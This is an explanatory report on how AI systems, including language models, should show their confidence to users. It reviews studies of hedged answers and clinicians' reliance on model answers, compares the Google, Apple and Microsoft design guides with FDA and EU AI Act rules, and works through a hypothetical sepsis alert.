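Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" made them less confident. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose phrasing matched the model's token probabilities, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

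But the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. When they overrode GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most readers knew little about the subjects, and as in the income experiment, knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone who doesn't have a better one.

### "I'm not sure, but" in answers to medical questions

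In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

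| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but" | 75% | 73% |
| AI, "It's not clear, but" | 78% | 68% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

The first-person hedge reduced agreement and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, and the evidence for the gain in accuracy is good. The general hedge had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system in future.

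Kim and colleagues attached the hedges to answers at random, so a hedged answer was as likely to be right as any other. The hedges helped because the AI was right only half the time, while people searching for themselves were right 74% of the time. Almost anything that made people rely on the AI less would have improved their results. With a more accurate AI, random hedges could do harm. A fair test of the wording in real use would put the hedges mainly on doubtful answers.

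This experiment expressed confidence in words, and a limited search found no experiment from 2026 in which clinicians or patients saw percentages from a language model. The closest study is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026). 46 dermatology physicians answered written questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

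The sources acted much like a confidence score. When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did. When physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. The numbers of cases are small, and physicians already persuaded by an answer may have been more likely to think the sources supported it. Still, a low confidence percentage might do little to stop a doctor from accepting an answer that a guideline appears to support.

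### Withholding doubtful answers or showing them with a warning

Senoglu and colleagues propose that a system advising clinicians should show an answer only when its confidence is above a threshold, because every wrong suggestion takes time to check and may mislead. Their simulation of this used a threshold of 6 on a ten-point scale and involved no clinicians.

On the easiest questions, the retrained MedGemma would show 74 of every 100 answers, 71 of them right, and withhold 26, about 10 of them right. Qwen2-VL would show 47 answers, 3 of them wrong, and withhold 53, about 21 of them right. Whether avoiding wrong answers justifies losing right ones depends on how well the clinician would do without the withheld answers.

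On the hardest questions, the threshold reduced the number of wrong answers MedGemma showed from 76 to 25 per 100 questions. But its confidence on these questions did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it probably showed only about 8 right answers alongside those 25. A doctor would see fewer wrong answers, but about three quarters of the answers shown would still be wrong, and they would appear to have passed a check.

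A system could also use a confidence threshold to choose which cases a clinician reviews, and handle the rest itself. At a threshold of 3, the retrained MedGemma would send 106 of every 1,000 easy cases for review, and 97 of these would be errors. Accuracy would rise from 80.5% on all the easy cases to 89% on those it kept, but 98 errors would still go unchecked. Before retraining, the same threshold would have flagged about one case in 1,000, because the model almost never stated low confidence.

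None of these studies compared withholding with warning directly, but Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. These are their estimates of how often people answered correctly:

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 78% | 65% |
| Answer with "I'm not sure, but" | 89% | 52% |
| Answer with "It's not clear, but" | 83% | 48% |

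An AI answer that began "I'm not sure, but" raised accuracy by about 11 points when it was right and lowered it by about 13 when it was wrong, compared with no AI answer. Showing it would raise accuracy on average if its chance of being right was above roughly 53%. For "It's not clear, but", the threshold is about 76%, so the best threshold depends on the wording of the warning. Both thresholds are very uncertain because they combine different groups of people and only eight questions. They also apply to people who could search the internet. A doubtful answer would do less harm to someone with no other source.

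Like a prediction set, a confidence threshold can hide a dangerous diagnosis. If a model suggests meningitis with a calibrated confidence of 20%, a rule that hides suggestions below 60% would remove one that a doctor needs to see.

A language model can also ask questions, which an image classifier can't. In Ren and colleagues' illustration of reliable confidence, the model asks about diarrhoea instead of diagnosing appendicitis from three symptoms, and reaches a confidence of 60. It then asks whether anyone else is ill and learns that the patient's wife and daughter fell sick after the same restaurant lunch. It diagnoses gastroenteritis only after that answer, with a confidence of 90. When the doubt comes from missing information, asking for it is better than hiding the answer or attaching a warning.

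## What design guides and regulators say about showing confidence

Developers deciding whether to show a confidence score can consult design guides from large technology companies. If the software is for medicine, they may also have to follow medical device law.

### Google's case against a bare percentage

Google PAIR accepts showing confidence but considers percentages risky because users must understand probability to interpret them. A novice may not know whether 80% is high or low for the task. A percentage can also create needless doubt. For example, a music app may show a 97% match for a song the user plays all the time, because models almost never reach 100%.

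Developers might leave confidence out if it wouldn't affect what users do, which is the point of Google PAIR's question about 85.8% and 87%. They might also leave it out if it could mislead users, who may blindly accept a result whose score is too high. When confidence is low, Google PAIR suggests naming several possible answers, such as New York, Tokyo or Los Angeles for a photo, so that users fall back on their own judgement. Developers who prefer categories such as high, medium and low should make clear what users should do in each case. They should test any of these choices with users first.

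The chapter ends with a list of 34 works but doesn't link them to particular claims, so a reader can't check any of these claims against a published study. Google PAIR says its advice also draws on dozens of Google's own studies, whose details are proprietary. A few of the listed works are clearly relevant. The title of one, by Fernandes and colleagues, says that certain graphs of uncertainty improved people's transit decisions. That supports showing uncertainty in some form, but it doesn't establish that percentages are risky.

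Other research supports some of these claims better than others. Many clinicians surveyed by Morgan and colleagues gave answers to a textbook probability question that were far from correct, so even professionals may misread a percentage. In the city-photo experiment, an inflated score increased overreliance, but participants still rejected most of the wrong answers, so "blindly" is too strong. Lists of alternatives have helped in some experiments and not in others.

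The question about 85.8% and 87% is a good test, but the difference can matter. If a hospital acts on scores of 86% or higher, the two scores lead to different actions, even when the evidence is too weak to tell them apart.

### Apple and Microsoft on the same problem

In its interface guidelines, Apple tells app developers to verify that higher confidence goes with better results, and not to show confidence if they aren't sure. This is sensible, but a weaker test than calibration. A model whose 90% predictions are right more often than its 80% predictions could pass it even if both scores were 20 points too high.

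Apple advises developers to translate a confidence score into something people already understand. Beside a new song, "Because you listen to pop music" is more useful than "97% match". An app that forecasts flight prices should suggest waiting for a better price instead of giving a percentage. Apple makes an exception for subjects in which people expect numbers, such as weather, sports and polls. A heart-disease calculator for doctors would probably fall under this exception.

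Microsoft's HAX Toolkit, a collection of guidelines for human-AI interaction, treats nearly the same product differently. Microsoft's *Kayak* presents a travel site's price forecast as a good example because it gives a confidence level for each prediction. Neither company cites a study comparing the two displays. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) charts how much Apple, Google and Microsoft emphasise topics such as confidence, calibration and multiple options, but that emphasis isn't evidence of whose advice works.

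Microsoft gives the most specific advice on digits. Its *Match the level of precision in UI communication with the system performance* (2021) recommends ranges, rounded numbers or words such as "about" for a system that may make mistakes, because overly precise numbers may inflate users' expectations. It cites published work, including Guo and colleagues on calibration, but none for the claim that extra digits inflate expectations. Its references on expectations instead support the claim that inflated expectations lead to frustration and abandoned products. The experiments on decimals found only small effects.

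Microsoft also recommends more precise numbers to convey high performance, but the number of digits should depend on how well the accuracy has been measured, not on how high it is. A program that was right in 600,000 of a million cases is mediocre, but "60.0%" describes it accurately. One that was right in 19 of 20 cases looks promising, but "95.0%" would be false precision.

The companies also differ on what to do when the model is uncertain. Google PAIR suggests listing alternatives, while Apple generally suggests hiding the result, especially if the user didn't ask for it. In Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt* (2021), a phone assistant that can't determine which contact to call asks whether the user means Bill G. or Bill C. This works because the uncertainty is about what the user wants, which the user knows. A doctor usually can't resolve a model's uncertainty about a diagnosis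 this way, although she may be able to supply a missing fact.

If developers offer several options, Apple's *Multiple options* recommends keeping the list short, putting the most likely option first and, where it makes sense, selecting it in advance. This saves time in a map app, but in a list of diagnoses it could lead anyone in a hurry to accept the first one without considering the others.

Some of the most useful advice for medicine is about errors rather than confidence scores. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* (2021) asks developers to help users understand how often the system is wrong. Microsoft's *Report system performance information* (2021) asks them to also cover the conditions and groups of users for which they suspect worse results, and warns against reporting only an overall figure. Because documentation is not enough, Microsoft's *Provide low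 performance alerts* also recommends alerting users to known or anticipated problems.

### When American law treats software as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, and *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, transcribes it. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows developers what to expect.

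Software for health professionals escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, diagnoses and single test results.
3. It supports or offers recommendations without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

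Most programs in the medical experiments described so far analyse images, so they would fail the first criterion whatever they displayed. One of FDA's examples of a device is software that examines an abnormality in an image and lists possible diagnoses in order of priority. It would also be a device if it gave only one diagnosis.

For software that works from ordinary records, a prioritised list of options can meet the third criterion, while a specific diagnostic output or a treatment directive does not. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements. The National Law Review notes that FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether there is only one appropriate option. A cautious developer might therefore add weak alternatives. This could do harm, because clinicians in the sepsis study mentioned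 earlier chose poor plans far more often when an AI had listed them.

FDA gives several examples of risk scores. They show that the same kind of number can fall on either side of the line.

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements | FDA continues to oversee the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future heart and circulation problems, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same prediction for the next 24 hours |
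| The same | The same prediction, but also using genetic data without established relevance |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

The decisions in the left-hand column are based on familiar data and are slow enough for a doctor to question them. Automation bias, or over-reliance on automated suggestions, can cause errors of commission, such as following bad advice, and errors of omission, such as doing nothing because no alert appeared. FDA considers this bias worse in urgent situations, when users can't adequately consider other information, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion.

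To meet that criterion, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it uses, how they built and tested it, and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also include "relevant patient-specific information and other knowns/unknowns", such as missing or corrupted data. This is the closest the guidance comes to a duty to disclose uncertainty about an individual patient. Its recommendations don't include a confidence score, and a score alone would be unlikely to satisfy them, because a doctor who sees only "78%" can't review the basis for the software's recommendation. FDA also recommends showing the most relevant information first and making more detail available, to avoid overloading users.

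One of its examples shows how demanding this can be. A program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics suggests what to do after a mammogram. The program counts as a device because doctors can't see which information it used, whether its training and test data were independent, or which factors most influenced the suggestion.

### What changed from the 2022 version

According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics argued that FDA's previous final guidance, from 2022, imposed conditions with no basis in the statute and so held back innovation. The 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, so software that gave one failed the third criterion. The long-term risk scores in the left-hand column are therefore among the outputs that benefit most clearly from the revision. Hardian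 Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists more explicit acceptance of single recommendations as one of three main changes.

FDA also stopped using automation bias and urgency to decide whether software meets the third criterion. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* argues that this lets professionals use software in more ways without it counting as a device. But the change makes little difference for urgent software, because FDA now considers both factors under the fourth criterion, and software must meet all four. On 29 January, FDA deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions from the version it had issued on 6 January.

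The process was also unusual. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that FDA made these changes without asking for public comment. FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

### Accuracy and automation bias in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems, which generally include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that deployers, such as hospitals, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, how the maker measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for specific groups of people.

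Article 14 requires the system to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output.

Neither article explicitly requires a confidence score for each case. A maker could report the overall accuracy correctly and still show badly calibrated scores on screen. Such scores would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that staff be able to interpret the output, but the articles don't mention calibration.

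Making people aware of automation bias may not help much by itself. In the city-photo experiment, telling people that the scores were too high made them follow fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. A maker who only added a warning to the manual might comply with the wording of Article 14 without improving decisions.

The requirements don't apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The National Law Review lists medical devices among such products. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for embedded ones. In the meantime, makers still have to follow the EU's existing law on medical devices.

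### A sepsis alert that prints "78%"

A hypothetical program checks hospital records for signs of sepsis. For a 71-year-old woman who had a hip operation yesterday, it displays "SEPSIS ALERT: 78%". The maker means she has a 78% chance of developing sepsis within 12 hours, but the screen doesn't show this, and a nurse could mistake the number for the program's overall accuracy. Her record also has no result for lactate, a blood test the program normally uses.

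In the maker's tests, 200 patients had a score near 78%, and 156 of them (78%) developed sepsis. Only 20 of the 40 who had just had surgery did (50%), perhaps because an operation can itself cause fever and inflammation, compared with 136 of the other 160 (85%). So the score is right on average but too high for a patient who has just had surgery.

| Guide or rule | What it would ask of the maker |
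|---|---|
| Google PAIR | Test whether the number helps staff decide, explain what it means, and give a reason for the alert |
| Apple | Check that the score tracks real outcomes, then prefer a suggested action to a percentage |
| Microsoft | Write "about 80%", report false alarms and missed cases, and warn of worse results after surgery |
| FDA guidance | Treat the program as a device under FDA oversight |
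| EU AI Act | From August 2028, state the accuracy and what affects it, and design the alert so that staff can question and override it |

Google PAIR's question about what the user should do differently is useful here. If the hospital calls a doctor whenever the risk is above 60%, staff would do the same at 78% and at 85%, so "high risk: call a doctor" would work as well. But the 50% rate after surgery is below the threshold, so the group figure could matter much more for this woman than the exact digits. With only 40 such patients, the true rate could be from about 35% to 65%, so the display could show "about half".

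Google PAIR's suggestion to list alternatives doesn't fit this program, which only predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis. The maker would have to build a different model to name other explanations, such as a reaction to the surgery. Apple's advice to hide low-confidence results could be dangerous. If the program hid results below 60%, staff would get no alert for a patient with a 40% risk and might take that as reassurance, which would be what FDA calls an error of omission.

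The maker couldn't avoid FDA oversight by changing the display. FDA's examples of devices that fail the third or fourth criterion include software that detects sepsis and alerts a health professional. Removing the percentage or adding other diagnoses wouldn't give the nurse more time to check the alert. But the guidance only covers whether the program is a device. Other requirements determine what a device has to display.

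For less urgent software, Apple's preference for suggested actions could create a legal problem. A program that lists suitable cholesterol drugs can fall outside device regulation, but one that converted its confidence into the instruction "prescribe this drug" would look more like a treatment directive.

A better alert might read: "High risk of sepsis in the next 12 hours. After recent surgery, about half of such alerts are correct. No lactate result." The last sentence follows advice from FDA, which wants missing inputs to appear in the output, and from Google PAIR, whose running app warns evening runners that its routes don't take street lighting into account. The maker would still have to test whether nurses read the message and respond sensibly.

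### Do makers owe users the uncertainty?

There is a good moral case for disclosure. The patient bears the harm if an alert is wrong, and the doctor has to answer for the decision. If the maker knows that half of such alerts after surgery are false and doesn't tell them, it has withheld information that could change their choice. An alert that shows only "call a doctor" also hides a value judgement, because someone decided how many false alarms to accept for each early warning. The hospital can't dispute that threshold unless it is told what it is.

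Google PAIR generally favours partial explanations, but wants complete disclosure for some decisions, such as those involving software that governments use in sentencing criminals, where a fair decision has to be open to challenge. It also argues that candour has a commercial benefit, because users who know that a prediction could be wrong may trust it less, but keep using the product longer because it disappoints them less. The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system again. That was after a single session, so it doesn't refute a claim about the long run, but it suggests that makers may have an interest in not disclosing uncertainty.

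The case for restraint is that a printed number may not inform the person who reads it. A nurse looking after eight patients may not have time to interpret a range and three caveats, and a patient may take 78% as a diagnosis. If nobody has checked the calibration, the number could leave both worse informed than a plain alert would. On this view, the maker's duty is to help people understand the risk, and a percentage is only one way to do that.

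This is a good reason to remove bad displays, but a weak reason to hide how reliable the program is. A maker who removes an unreliable percentage and says nothing leaves the user to guess how far to trust the alert. It would be more honest to say that nobody has tested the program on patients like this one. The maker can also give different people different amounts of detail. The hospital needs the full test results, including those for small groups, before it buys the program. The nurse needs a sentence or two, with more available on request.

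It is less clear what patients are owed, because Articles 13 and 14 are about the hospital and its staff, and the FDA guidance is about software for professionals. Riley and colleagues would tell patients about the uncertainty if they ask. Telling other patients would also be reasonable when the uncertainty could affect a choice they have to make. The woman with the hip operation probably doesn't need a percentage before a blood test, but if her doctor proposes a second operation to look for an infection, she should know that about half of such alerts after surgery are wrong.
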